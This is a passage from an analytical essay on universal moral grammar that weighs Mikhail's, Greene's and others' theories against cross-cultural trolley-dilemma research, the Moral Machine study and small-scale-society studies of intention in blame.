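The descriptions diverge when the listener traces the causes, because the rescue depends on the man being hit only in the footbridge case. In both cases, saving five lives outweighs one death and the bystander has no better alternative. But in the footbridge case she intends the battery, so the principle of double effect does not justify it.

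The rule against battery also avoids what philosophers call the problem of closeness. The bystander on the bridge could say that she does not intend the man's death, and that she would be delighted if he stopped the trolley and survived. If the only relevant rule were against intentional killing, double effect might excuse her. But she can't say that she does not intend the trolley to hit him, since that is how she plans to stop it.

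The switch and footbridge cases also differ in other ways, such as whether the bystander touches the man. Mikhail therefore used a more closely matched pair. In both, she can divert the trolley to a side track that loops back towards the five. In the first case, a heavy man on the loop would stop the trolley, so she needs it to hit him. In the second, a heavy object would stop it, and a man happens to be standing in front of the object. Under the model, she may divert the trolley only in the second case. People approve of diverting it more often in that case, but the difference is much smaller than between the switch and footbridge cases. Whether the man is used as a means seems to matter, but it probably does not fully explain the original contrast.

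Even if the theory matches people's verdicts, their minds may not go through these steps. Researchers have tried to test the descriptions directly by asking participants whether an agent did one thing "by" doing another, or "in order to" do another. In one such experiment, participants' answers were not related to their moral judgements in the way the theory predicts. *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions* objects to the last step, arguing that Mikhail has not shown how the processes he describes generate an "ought". A law clerk could sort acts into batteries and non-batteries without thinking that anyone ought to avoid committing battery. If Mikhail adds a rule that battery is forbidden, he assumes the "ought" and still needs to explain where it comes from.

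### The missing parameters

Hauser and colleagues explain moral variation with the principles-and-parameters model, in which each culture's settings determine its exceptions to the shared principles. Their main example is killing over adultery. They report that in several Arab countries a wife's relatives are expected to kill her if her husband catches her with another man, while in the American South the husband was historically expected to kill her to restore his honour. They conclude that the difference lies in how a society puts a wrong right.

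This might suggest a parameter for who has to respond to an offence, although Hauser and colleagues do not define one, list its possible settings or say what else would change with it. They present the existence of moral parameters as a question for research. Mikhail's trolley model has fixed rules and no parameters.

A parameter is useful in linguistics because one setting is supposed to explain several differences between languages. English puts verbs before their objects and has prepositions, while Japanese puts verbs after their objects and has postpositions. A linguist who knows the order of verb and object in a language can therefore make a good guess about whether it has prepositions or postpositions, and that guess can turn out to be wrong.

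A moral parameter should work in the same way. For example, a hypothetical parameter might determine whether failing to prevent a harm counts as causing it. In societies where it does, people should condemn both the passer-by who ignores a drowning stranger and the neighbour who says nothing about a rotten bridge almost as strongly as someone who caused the harm directly. A society that treated the passer-by like a killer but the neighbour as blameless would be evidence against the parameter. The theory currently lacks predictions of this kind.

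Without a list of parameters, the theory does not predict how societies will differ, and its defenders could add a parameter for each new custom, just as a relativist could add a setting.

If the rules about battery and double effect are universal, as the fixed part of the theory holds, people everywhere should be more willing to approve of the switch than of the push. Experimenters have tested this prediction in dozens of countries. In the terms introduced earlier, Mikhail claims that people share certain features, such as intention and harmful contact, and part of how they weigh them, but he says little about scope.

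In *The Nature of Morals*, Carchidi (2019) defends a version in which the intuitions behind norms are innate, though the norms themselves are not, and in which human biology allows only limited diversity. This version, too, would need a list of those intuitions drawn up in advance to make predictions.

### Greene's account by emotion and personal force

The psychologist Joshua Greene explains the trolley judgements differently. He thinks the idea of harming someone at close quarters triggers an emotional reaction that makes people reject the act, while they judge more impersonal cases mainly by reasoning about harms and benefits. In 2001 he and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered moral dilemmas, and found that "personal" dilemmas such as the footbridge produced more activity in regions associated with emotion than impersonal ones did.

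Mikhail objected in *Any Animal Whatever* that Greene's two groups of dilemmas differed in much more than how personal they were. Of the 25 personal dilemmas, 22 described intentional battery or homicide, two involved rape or sexual assault, and one described a negligent failure to rescue. The 19 impersonal dilemmas included only five batteries, one of them purposeful. The rest covered matters such as fraud, tax evasion, theft and environmental policy. Mikhail argues that people first recognise an act as a battery, a rape or a murder, and that this recognition causes the emotion.

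Mikhail is right that the comparison was confounded. Acts that meet the legal definition of battery also tend to be upsetting, so the scans could not show whether the classification or the emotion produced the verdict. But the confound does not show that his own explanation is correct.

Greene and his colleagues later tested a narrower idea, that people object to personal force, meaning that the agent's own muscles move the victim. They compared pushing a man off a footbridge with dropping him through a trapdoor by pulling a switch. Roughly twice as many participants approved of the trapdoor. On Mikhail's analysis, both acts are intentional battery used as a means, so double effect should justify neither.

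The evidence favours the view that people respond to both intention and personal force. In Mikhail's loop cases, the bystander does the same thing with her hands in each case, but people's judgements still depend to some extent on whether she needs the man to be hit. Greene's group also found that personal force mattered mainly when the harm was intended. Mikhail could adjust his model to treat some batteries as worse than others, but the legal definition he borrowed would not explain why pushing a man is worse than dropping him through a trapdoor.

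Hauser and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong version of their theory. On the weak version, the mind has to work out who did what to whom, and why, before it can react with emotion or reasoning. Greene could accept this. On the strong version, that unconscious analysis produces the verdict by itself and emotion comes afterwards, so people with damaged emotional circuits should still make normal moral judgements. Michael Koenigs and colleagues reported in 2007 that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in emotion, were unusually willing to approve of personal harms that would save more lives. This is evidence against the strong version, but it is not decisive, because the patients judged many other cases normally and the experiment used Greene's dilemmas, which Mikhail considers badly classified.

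### Prinz's resistance to the analogy

In "Resisting the Linguistic Analogy", a commentary on Hauser and colleagues' chapter, Jesse Prinz argues that emotions shaped by upbringing can explain moral judgement without a special grammar. On this kind of account, people have learned to feel bad both about killing and about letting people die. The thought of pushing a man to his death is so vivid that the bad feeling about killing is stronger. The thought of pulling a switch is less disturbing, so the larger number of lives counts for more.

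Defenders of the analogy can reply that a feeling has to be about something. A listener can't be horrified by a murder until she has distinguished it from an accident, which requires analysing causes and intentions. Prinz can accept this, because people also need to understand causes and intentions to follow a football match or a film. The reply therefore supports only the weak version of the theory. To establish the strong version, defenders would have to show that some of the rules are specifically moral and that learned emotions could not produce the same judgements.

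Morality also differs from language in ways that make the comparison less helpful. Hauser and colleagues concede that people who learn about an unconscious moral principle may start to use it deliberately, while linguists don't speak differently after discovering a rule of grammar. A philosopher who realises that her verdict depends on personal force may decide that personal force shouldn't matter. People can also understand much of a foreign morality they reject, whereas an Italian who has never studied Chinese understands almost none of it.

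### Wrongs that are not batteries

Mikhail's rules work best for physical harm. Participants condemned the incest in Haidt's story, even though it involves no harmful battery for the model to detect. The rules about battery and homicide also do not cover broken promises, unequal shares, disrespect towards parents or forbidden foods.

Mikhail presents the reach of the battery rule as a strength. He examines eight influential works in ethics and psychology, by researchers including Philippa Foot, James Rachels and Elliot Turiel, and argues that all of them implicitly rely on cases of harmful battery. This suggests that one rule may explain results that researchers have treated separately, and also that they have been studying a rather small part of morality.

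Mikhail draws cases from the law of contracts and agency as well as crimes and torts, so he could also use his method to look for unconscious rules about promises or property. Kürthy (2019), in *"Ought Implies Can" as a Principle of the Moral Faculty*, argues that the linguistic analogy is the most productive framework for moral psychology and applies it to the principle that people are obliged to do only what they can do. But property, marriage and inheritance rules differ between societies much more than basic rules about assault do, so the further researchers extend the model into these areas, the more they will need the parameters that nobody has specified.

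Even in cases of physical harm, not everyone gives the answers Mikhail's theory predicts. In *Against the Linguistic Analogy*, Martin (2012) points out that substantial minorities dissent about trolley cases, that men and women judge differently, and that people tend to favour kin, the young and members of their own group. He argues that Mikhail has either put the wrong rules into the grammar or chosen the wrong kind of model.

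A defender could say that the minorities have a different moral dialect. This fits Harman's idea that each person has her own I-morality, but it weakens the claim that the rules are universal. A defender could instead say that favouring one's kin is a performance error, like a slip of the tongue, but that reply needs independent evidence. In many societies people believe, after calm reflection, that they have stronger duties to relatives than to strangers, so favouring kin looks like a considered judgement.

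### Mahlmann, Carchidi and human rights

Matthias Mahlmann (2023), a legal theorist in Zurich, defends a broader theory of this kind in *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law*. He proposes that principles of justice, altruism and respect guide moral judgement. Justice requires people to receive things in proportion to a relevant criterion, and altruism requires a direct intention to benefit someone else. In his example, Pawel helps Mio only because he wants to feel like a nice person. Pawel knows he will benefit her, but this is not his aim, and Mahlmann doubts that his action deserves moral praise.

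Mahlmann explains the footbridge case by the principle that respect requires people not to treat others merely as means, while Mikhail explains it by the rule against battery. The two explanations differ on cases where someone uses a person without touching them. A man who tricks a stranger into carrying drugs through customs violates Mahlmann's principle but does not commit battery. Mahlmann's theory therefore covers more of morality, but "merely as means" is harder to define than "harmful contact", and it is less clear what evidence would count against the theory.

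Mahlmann relies heavily on the distinction between competence and performance. He complains that some psychologists claim to study moral competence when they are really studying how distractions, such as a bad smell, affect moral judgements. Loud techno music can make people worse at mathematics, but it doesn't reveal how the mind does mathematics. He also considers opinions on politically charged subjects such as abortion unsuitable for studying the moral faculty, and suggests using artificial cases with few cultural associations. This is a sensible way to look for a shared mechanism, but it cannot show how much people agree overall, because it excludes many of their disagreements from the start.

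Mahlmann connects the principle of justice with human rights. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A just system gives out rights in proportion to a relevant criterion.
2. The only reasonable criterion for fundamental rights is being human.
3. Everyone is equally human.
4. A just system therefore gives everyone equal fundamental rights.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which the psychology of justice does not establish. An aristocrat could accept that equals deserve equal treatment and still insist that noble birth was the relevant criterion for equality. Mahlmann recognises that historical struggles over rights were often about such criteria, and about whether women, for example, counted as fully human. If so, people shared an abstract principle but disagreed about its scope, which determined who could vote or own property. He also accepts that societies may legitimately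 realise his principles of justice, solidarity and dignity through different institutions.

Mikhail also links moral psychology to human rights. "Toward a Universal Moral Grammar", the last chapter of his book *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011), opens with several quotations, including Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which describes all human beings as "endowed with reason and conscience". Carchidi develops the connection by asking how the Declaration's drafters managed to agree.

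The Human Rights Commission had eighteen members from countries including the United States, the Soviet Union, China, India, Egypt and Lebanon. United Nations staff studied the world's constitutions and prepared more than 400 pages of commentary on different conceptions of rights. Carchidi suggests that as the drafters argued over particular rights and revised their principles to fit their intuitions, they came closer to a moral core that all humans share. He accepts that universal moral grammar cannot fully explain the Declaration and that historical and social processes also contributed.

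The drafting history is compatible with his explanation but does not favour it over others. Carchidi himself reports that the commission set aside the question of what human rights are based on and concentrated on specific problems, and that its members knew they had to finish before the Cold War made agreement impossible. Delegates could have accepted the same article for different reasons, or because they wanted a compromise before the deadline. The delegates were also not a representative sample of humanity, since many peoples still lived under colonial rule and had no government of their own to send anyone.

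## Trolley dilemmas in dozens of countries

Psychologists can now put the same moral question to tens of thousands of people around the world, a much broader sample than the eighteen members of the Human Rights Commission. They have mostly used trolley dilemmas, which let them test Mikhail's prediction that people everywhere accept pulling the switch more readily than pushing the man.

The ordering of the cases (which act more people accept) is easy to confuse with the level of approval (how many people accept each act). In one country, 90 per cent of people might accept the switch and 60 per cent the push, while in another the figures might be 40 and 10 per cent. The ordering would be the same in both countries, but a majority would accept the push only in the first. Mikhail's rules are mainly meant to explain the ordering.

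### Russian and Western volunteers

*Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* (Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser, 2016) compared 327 Russians with 332 people from English-speaking Western countries, all volunteers who had visited the experiment's website. Each participant judged 30 stories in which one person dies and five live, on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). The stories formed 18 pairs. Six pairs tested whether judgements depended on the harm being a means or a side effect, six on whether the agent touched the victim, and six on whether the agent acted or merely let the harm happen.

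Russian and Western men and women all tended to judge harm more severely when it was a means to an end, involved physical contact or resulted from an action. Comparing the 18 pairs in each of these four groups gives 72 comparisons. The average difference was in the predicted direction in all 72, although 14 of the differences were not statistically significant.

The size of the effect depended more on the story than on the country. The researchers measured it with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. One pair of stories about means and side effects, involving a fire, produced values between 0.71 and 0.77 in all four groups. Another pair, involving a shark, tested the same distinction and produced values between 0.09 and 0.33. A pair about actions and omissions on a ship was an exception,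 with almost no effect on Russians (0.11 for men and 0.01 for women) but a clear one on Westerners (0.30 and 0.62).

Westerners approved of the sacrifices somewhat more than Russians did overall (*d* = 0.38). Part of this gap arose because the Western sample had a higher proportion of men (58 per cent, compared with 27 per cent in the Russian sample), and men approved more than women in both cultures. With equal numbers of men and women in each sample, the gap would have been about a quarter smaller. Arutyunova and colleagues report that Western men approved more than Russian men, while the women did not differ significantly. But their test of whether culture affected the sexes differently was not significant, so we can't yet conclude that the gap exists only among men.

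### Three cases in 42 countries

In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed answers from a far larger sample of 70,000 people, with at least 200 from each country. They had added the classic dilemmas to the Moral Machine, a popular website about driverless cars. Visitors saw drawings of two possible outcomes and chose what "the man in blue" should do in the switch case, the footbridge case and a loop case like Mikhail's, in which the trolley stops only because it hits the man.

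In all 42 countries, participants approved of the switch most often, the loop less often and the footbridge least often. Approval averaged 81 per cent across countries for the switch, 72 for the loop and 51 for the footbridge. Many Labs 2 had earlier used the same cases in 19 countries, with smaller samples. Approval was higher for the switch than for the loop in 17 of them, though the difference was statistically significant in only 11. The two countries where the order was reversed had a median of 39 participants per case, so those reversals may well be due to chance.

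Levels of approval varied far more than the ranking of the three cases. According to the Max Planck Society's *Sacrifice one person in order to save five?* (2020), 82 per cent of the German participants approved of the switch and 49 per cent of the push. In China the figures were 58 and 32 per cent. In Vietnam 66 per cent approved of the push, more than approved of the switch in China. Yet the Vietnamese and Chinese participants ranked the three cases in the same order.

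The loop case helps show what produces the ordering. It differs from the switch mainly in that the trolley has to hit the man, and from the footbridge mainly in that nobody pushes him. The step from switch to loop was small. Awad and colleagues report an effect size of about 0.10 on Cohen's *h*, a measure for comparing percentages. Applying the usual formula to the country averages would give about 0.21, which is still small. Estimates of this step varied widely among countries with few participants but converged among those with many, as expected if the true difference were similar everywhere and the variation were mostly noise. The step from loop to footbridge was about twice as large, and there the countries with the most participants differed more from one another.

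Using a man as a means seems to have a small effect on judgements that is similar across countries, while pushing him has a larger effect that varies. This is a mixed result for Mikhail. Double effect, as he applies it, should forbid diverting the trolley in the loop case, where the rescue depends on its hitting the man, but 72 per cent of participants in the average country accepted doing so. A defender can reply that many people find it hard to decide whether this death is intended or merely foreseen, but can't say the same of the footbridge case, where about half of the participants approved of pushing the man, which the theory also forbids.

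The averages fell in the same order in all 42 countries, but most participants in a typical country may not have shown that pattern themselves. In the average country, 81 per cent approved of the switch and 51 per cent approved of the push. The share who accepted the switch but rejected the push was therefore at least 30 per cent, the difference between the two figures, and at most 49 per cent, the share who did not approve of the push.

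### Greene's experiments in 45 countries

The footbridge case combines a push with a plan to use the man's body, and Greene's experiments on personal force were meant to separate the two. Bago and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated those experiments in 45 countries on every inhabited continent. They replaced the large man on the footbridge with a workman wearing a heavy backpack. Each participant judged only one of six variants, so no one could adjust one answer to fit another, as Awad's participants might have done because they saw all three cases.

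The researchers grouped the countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. In all three, people judged the sacrifice less acceptable when the agent used personal force, which supports the view that this feature matters everywhere.

Greene found that personal force mattered mainly when the agent intended the harm. Bago and colleagues found the same interaction between force and intention in the Western cluster. In the Eastern and Southern clusters, the evidence was inconclusive because the result depended on which participants the researchers excluded.

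IFLScience's *People react to the trolley problem the same way across the planet* puts the number of people surveyed at over 41,000. *Would you sacrifice a human to save five others?*, from Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest, where several of the researchers work, gives the number analysed as more than 27,000. If both figures are right, about a third of the respondents were excluded. Detecting an interaction also usually requires many more participants than detecting a simple effect. The inconclusive result therefore leaves open whether Greene's full pattern is universal or Western, and does not show that people in Asia or Latin America judge force and intention separately.

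### Why approval differs between countries

Early explanations of the level of approval contrasted East and West. Ahlenius and Tännsjö (2012), in *Chinese and Westerners Respond Differently to the Trolley Dilemmas*, surveyed 3,000 randomly selected people in the United States, Russia and China. Arutyunova and colleagues report that in the switch dilemma, 81 per cent of respondents approved in the United States, 63 per cent in Russia and 52 per cent in China. But Awad and colleagues cite the same survey as finding no gap between Russians and Americans, which is hard to reconcile with those percentages. Both groups agree that the Chinese respondents approved least.

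Gold, Colman and Pulford (2014), in *Cultural differences in responses to real-life and hypothetical trolley problems*, found a similar difference when the choice had real consequences. In a laboratory trolley problem with economic incentives, Chinese participants were less willing than British participants to sacrifice one person for five. But several other comparisons found no cultural difference. In a 2023 review of 14 studies, Natalie Gold called the evidence "rather mixed".

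A simple contrast between East and West does not fit the 42-country data well. Participants in the United States were among the most willing in the West to accept the sacrifice, and those in China and Japan were among the least willing in the East, so researchers who compared only those countries probably exaggerated the regional difference. Bago and colleagues also found no strong association between judgements and how individualist or collectivist a country was, so individualism does not seem to explain the differences either.

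Awad and colleagues instead propose an explanation based on relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. In experiments, people who approve of the sacrifice seem less trustworthy to others and less attractive as partners. Where people keep the same friends and associates for life, a bad reputation is harder to escape, so they may avoid expressing approval or even feeling it. As this account predicts, approval was higher in countries with higher relational mobility. The correlation was 0.67 for the switch, 0.56 for the loop and 0.64 for the footbridge, and it persisted after the researchers controlled for individualism, wealth and religiosity.

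These correlations are strong, but they are based on few countries. Only 23 of the 42 had a measure of relational mobility, and most of the relationship came from the Asian countries among them, of which the reported significance levels imply there were about six. Neighbouring countries also share much of their history, so they are not independent tests. Awad and colleagues mention exploring four other national characteristics, including the rule of law and the looseness of social norms, and with so few countries several explanations could fit equally well.

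The reasoning behind the proposal could also support the opposite prediction. As the researchers acknowledge, people in a mobile society have to compete for partners and might be even more anxious to seem trustworthy. The experiments on trust all took place in Western societies with high mobility, so nobody has shown that approving of the sacrifice harms a person's standing more where mobility is low. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, told the Max Planck Society that it was too early to draw a clear causal link.

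In *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, Jiang and Harvey (2025) looked more directly at the influence of other people's opinions. They asked English and Chinese participants how likely they were to act, and how many people out of 100 would find the act morally acceptable. In both groups, participants' ratings of their own likelihood of acting were lower than their estimates of how many people would accept the act. The gap was larger among the Chinese participants, who were also less likely to say they would pull the switch. Jiang and Harvey infer that the Chinese participants paid more attention to what others would think. This is possible, but if they had simply followed the opinions they attributed to others, their own answers should have been closer to those estimates than the English participants' answers were.

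In some versions of the experiment, the trolley would only injure the people it hit, with no lasting effects. Neither the English nor the Chinese participants were more willing to sacrifice one person's health for the health of five than one life for five lives. Gold and others had argued that Mikhail's theory of universal moral grammar predicts this, because pushing someone into a trolley's path is battery whether or not he dies. However, someone who only compared the number of victims would also give the same answer in both versions.

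Acceptance of sacrifices like the one on the footbridge also changes within a society. Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues found that it had risen over recent decades, to about 45 to 60 per cent among participants born after 1990. An innate rule cannot have changed that fast, so upbringing or circumstances must affect acceptance to some degree.

### A village in Nicaragua

Almost all of these participants could read a major language and use the internet. Winking and Koster (2021), in *Small-scale utilitarianism*, presented the dilemmas in a village of about 350 Mayangna and Miskito people in a Nicaraguan forest reserve. The villagers grow most of their own food and regularly work together on communal projects. Besides the trolley cases, the researchers used stories about a cattle stampede that threatens five people. In one version, a man can save the five by closing a gate, which diverts the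 cattle towards one man. In another, he can save them by pushing a man off a fence into the cattle's path.

In the first study, 95 villagers said whether they would act. In the second, 120 villagers rated a man who had acted, on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good).

| Story | Would act | Mean rating of the act |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley, pull the switch | 93.5% | 3.70 |
| Trolley, push the man | 78.1% | 3.64 |
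| Stampede, close the gate | 93.9% | 3.68 |
| Stampede, push the man | 62.1% | 3.44 |

All four comparisons follow the usual ordering, but only the stampede pair in the first study showed a significant difference. In the second study, the difference for the trolley pair was close to zero (*d* = 0.06), whereas one earlier study of the contrast between switch and footbridge had reported an effect of 2.1. The researchers had enough participants to reliably detect a medium or large effect, but not a small one. The villagers may respond to the same features as other people, but in the second study those features had very little effect on their judgements.

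Approval was also unusually high in the village. A larger share of villagers said they would pull the switch or close the gate than approved of the switch in any of the 42 countries. Villagers were also more willing to push someone than people in any of those countries, except that acceptance of the footbridge push in Vietnam was slightly higher than villagers' acceptance of the push in the stampede. Part of the difference may come from the question, since the villagers said what they would do and the website's visitors said what someone else should do. But the villagers also rated the acts favourably in the second study, and the reasons they gave were mostly about numbers.

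Some villagers gave reasons that few city dwellers would think of. One said that burying five men is a lot of work. Another said that the Mayangna are few, so losing five would be serious, and a third worried about the children the five men would leave behind. A small focus group agreed that one should always save the greater number, but also that they would not close the gate if the person on the other side were a woman. The standard dilemmas would not have revealed that the victim's sex mattered more to this group than the number of lives saved.

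The exact figures are uncertain. Among the 47 people who took part in both rounds of the first study, the proportion who refused to act rose from 8.5 per cent to 27.7 per cent. That change, in one village over a short time, is almost as large as the difference between Germany and China in the switch dilemma.

Other small-scale societies have given very different results. Winking and Koster cite research by Piotr Sorokowski and colleagues among the Yali of Papua, in Indonesia, who rarely agreed to sacrifice one man for five. They seem to have feared revenge from the dead man's relatives. If so, they were also considering consequences, but ones the story left out. In a Maya community in Mexico, participants judged harm to be worse when it involved physical contact or was used as a means to an end, as people do elsewhere. But like the Nicaraguan villagers, they did not distinguish between causing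 harm and allowing it.

Greater approval of the sacrifice in the switch case than in the footbridge case therefore remains a plausible universal, since no society has clearly reversed this order. But in Nicaragua the difference was almost too small to measure. The distinction between acts and omissions is a weaker candidate, because it was missing in two of the few small communities tested. Overall approval of the sacrifice varies more widely than it does across the 42 countries, with one village above nearly all of them and the Yali below.

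### The Moral Machine

Awad and his colleagues originally built their website to find out whom people would want a driverless car to save, and reported the results in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). In each session, a visitor saw 13 accidents in which a car could stay on course or swerve, and each choice would kill different characters. The accidents varied in nine features, including the number of characters, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were humans or pets, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The researchers combined these features in many ways so that they could estimate how much each one changed a character's chance of being spared. The site collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

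The strongest preferences worldwide were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for saving more lives is consistent with the high approval of pulling the switch in most countries.

The researchers then grouped 130 countries into three clusters by how similar their preferences were. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster included Japan and Taiwan but also Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consisted largely of Latin America, along with France and some countries it once ruled. People in the Eastern cluster had a weaker preference for saving the young. People in the Southern cluster had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets and a stronger preference for saving women. South China Morning Post's *People in China want self-driving cars to protect passengers first*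 reports that people in China were more inclined than Westerners to save passengers at the expense of pedestrians.

Most of these differences are in how strongly people hold the same preferences. People in all three clusters favoured the young, for example, but to different degrees. The number of clusters is partly the researcher's choice, because the method joins the most similar countries first and keeps merging groups until the researcher stops it or only one is left. The three clusters are a convenient summary of the data, but they are not evidence that there are three distinct kinds of moral psychology.

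The forced choice makes the weaker preferences hard to interpret. A visitor who thought social status should be irrelevant still had to choose which character would die. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) also let participants choose to treat both sides equally, and most did so for features such as sex and status. The website may therefore have measured which way people lean when they have to break a tie, rather than what they think is right.

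The scenes also removed all uncertainty. As the South China Morning Post notes, they assumed that a car could tell for certain whether a pedestrian was a child or an adult. This helps isolate a preference, but people might give less weight to age if they thought the car could misjudge it.

### Online volunteers and translated stories

The people who visit such a website are not typical of their countries. About 20,000 of the 70,000 participants in the study of the classic dilemmas answered questions about themselves. Three-quarters of them were men, three-quarters were younger than 32, and 73 per cent had been to college. They were also more progressive and less religious than average. Since men and younger people approved more in the Russian and Western samples, the site's figures probably overstate approval in the general population.

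This bias is less of a threat to the ordering, which Arutyunova and colleagues found in both sexes. It matters more for comparing approval levels between countries, because the site may have attracted different kinds of people in each. The random survey provides a partial check for China, where 52 per cent of its respondents approved of the switch, compared with 58 per cent of the website's visitors. Most of the 42 countries have no such check.

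Many participants must have read the dilemmas in a foreign language, because Awad and colleagues offered them in ten languages, which did not include Vietnamese, Italian, Turkish or Greek. Albert Costa and colleagues reported in *Your Morals Depend on Language* (2014) that people are more willing to push the man when they read the footbridge case in a foreign language. This may explain some of the 66 per cent approval in Vietnam, although participants in Italy and Turkey faced the same difficulty and approved of the push less often.

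Even when a translation is accurate, people may be answering different questions. The researchers variously asked what a man should do, whether his act was permissible, how good it was, and what the participants themselves would do. In one experiment that Jiang and Harvey describe, 85 per cent of participants said they would make the sacrifice, but only 65 per cent considered it permissible. That 20-point gap is close to the difference between Germany and China on the switch dilemma. If a translated word falls somewhere between "should" and "would", its effect on the answers could therefore be mistaken for a cultural difference in morality.

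A website also records a choice without the reasons for it. In Nicaragua, an assistant answered questions about the stories, and most villagers made comments that helped the researchers check whether the villagers had understood them. If the Yali had taken part online, their refusals would have looked as if they came from a strict rule against killing.

Recruiting more online volunteers would not show why the ordering is so widespread. Awad and colleagues think basic cognitive processes explain it better than cultural norms do, but Jiang and Harvey object that the paper gives no evidence for this. The volunteers in all 42 countries had access to the internet, most of those surveyed had been to college, and all of them lived under laws that punish pushing someone to their death, so they could have learned to treat pushing as especially bad. To tell whether the ordering is learned or innate,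 researchers would need many more results from communities that have less in common, and they have tried trolley dilemmas in only a handful of these.

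## Accidents and intentions in small-scale societies

The distinction between hurting someone on purpose and hurting them by accident is much coarser than the one in trolley dilemmas, between a death that is a means and one that is a side effect. Mikhail's model depends on this coarser distinction, since a man who trips and knocks into a stranger did not intend the contact and so has not committed battery. Hauser suggested that the distinction might be universal, according to an essay from ProSocial World. If people in some societies ignored it, they would not be analysing acts in the way moral grammar describes.

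Until recently, most experimental evidence suggested that intention is basic to blame. In *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*, Curtin, Barrett and colleagues (2020) note that babies who cannot yet speak prefer a puppet that tried and failed to help over one that tried and failed to hinder. They also quote an old maxim of English criminal law, that an act does not make a man guilty unless his mind is guilty too. But psychologists had done nearly all of these experiments in industrial societies, which may have borrowed moral and legal ideas from one another.

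### Ten societies and four offences

Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, gave the same stories to 322 people in ten places. Eight were small-scale societies: the Hadza of Tanzania, the Himba of Namibia, the Karo Batak of Sumatra, the Martu of Australia, the Shuar of Ecuador, the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea, the Tsimane of Bolivia and the villagers of Yasawa Island in Fiji. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, in rural Ukraine.

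In the stories, a man takes someone else's bag, hits someone, poisons a village well or eats a food that his community disapproves of. Sometimes he does it on purpose and sometimes by accident, for example because he mistakes the bag for his own. Other versions leave out his intention but give him a motive for the act, such as past quarrels with the man he hits, or a reason to avoid it, such as wanting to impress the other man. Each participant heard four stories and rated, on five-point scales, how bad each act was, whether the man deserved punishment and what others would think of him.

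The three ratings were correlated, and a motive had much the same effect as an explicit intention, so the researchers compared "high intent" stories (deliberate or motivated) with "low intent" ones. Across all ten societies, high intent multiplied the odds of a harsher judgement by 5. For example, if half of the participants gave a low-intent act at least a certain severity rating, about 83 per cent would give a high-intent act at least that rating. The factor was 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning, but only 1.5 for the food taboo, where the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

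The effect of intention was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and not significant overall among the Himba and the Yasawans. For theft and poisoning, intention mattered a great deal in the two Western communities but little or not at all among the Hadza, the Himba and the Yasawans. In the statistical model, high intent would multiply the odds by about 3 in a society one standard deviation below the average, and by about 8 in a society one standard deviation above it.

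These estimates are imprecise for any single society. Yasawa supplied 66 of the participants, and the other nine places averaged 28 each. In a typical society, only about 14 people would have heard the high-intent version of a given offence, and about 14 the low-intent version. A sample that small could easily show no effect of intention on how the Hadza judged theft, even if the true effect were moderate.

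### Which excuses people accept

In another set of stories, one man always hit another, and the researchers varied his reason.

| Reason for the blow | How people judged it |
|---|---|
| Self-defence against an attacker | A strong excuse almost everywhere, and praiseworthy in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa |
| Necessity (he had to reach a bucket to put out a fire) | A strong excuse almost everywhere, and praiseworthy in Storozhnitsa |
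| Insanity | A strong excuse in some places, including Los Angeles, but no excuse in Yasawa |
| Mistake (he thought he was stopping a fight, but the men were playing) | A strong excuse in some places, including Los Angeles, but no excuse in Yasawa |
| A belief that hitting weak people toughens them up and is praiseworthy | No excuse anywhere |

Barrett and colleagues distinguish two versions of the claim that intention matters universally. In the strong version, people everywhere consider an agent's reasons in most moral judgements, especially about harm. The results count against this. In the weak version, reasons play some part in every society, though not always the same part. The researchers think their results support this version, citing the wide acceptance of self-defence and necessity. "Every society" here means the nine with data on excuses, since Curtin and colleagues note that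 nobody collected such data from the Himba.

However, self-defence and necessity are weak evidence that people consider intentions. An observer can see an attack or a fire, and could approve of the response without considering what the person was thinking. The excuses on which societies disagreed were insanity and mistaken belief, which exist only in the person's mind. This matters most for Yasawa, where intention had no detectable effect on judgements of any of the four offences, so self-defence and necessity were the only evidence that Yasawans considered a person's reasons at all.

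Nobody excused the man in the story who sincerely believed that hitting weak people was right. Barrett and colleagues therefore suggest that a weak form of moral objectivism may be universal or nearly so. But the man disagreed with his own community, so the result does not show how people would judge a foreigner who followed the customs of his own country.

### Norms against guessing at other minds

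Ethnographers have reported that people in parts of the Pacific consider it impossible or improper to say what someone else is thinking, an attitude they call "opacity of mind". Among the Bosavi of Papua New Guinea, adults correct children who mention feelings and direct them to what is visible, such as crying rather than sadness. Yasawans have similar norms, which might explain why they put so little weight on intention.

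McNamara, Willard and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies* by comparing 151 Yasawans with 219 Indo-Fijians and 561 Canadians and Americans. The Indo-Fijians descend from labourers the British brought from India. Like Yasawans, they rely heavily on their families, but they have no norm against discussing other people's minds. A general contrast between collectivist and individualist societies would therefore not explain a difference between the two Fijian groups.

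The researchers added stories about failed attempts, in which someone means harm but causes none. A person who cares mostly about intention should judge a failed attempt more harshly than an accident, and a person who cares mostly about outcomes should do the reverse. The table gives differences in points on a five-point scale.

| Comparison with an accident | Yasawans | Indo-Fijians | North Americans |
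|---|---|---|---|
| Badness of a deliberate violation | 0.29 worse | 1.36 worse | 0.66 worse |
| Badness of a failed attempt | 0.20 better | 0.85 worse | 0.50 worse |
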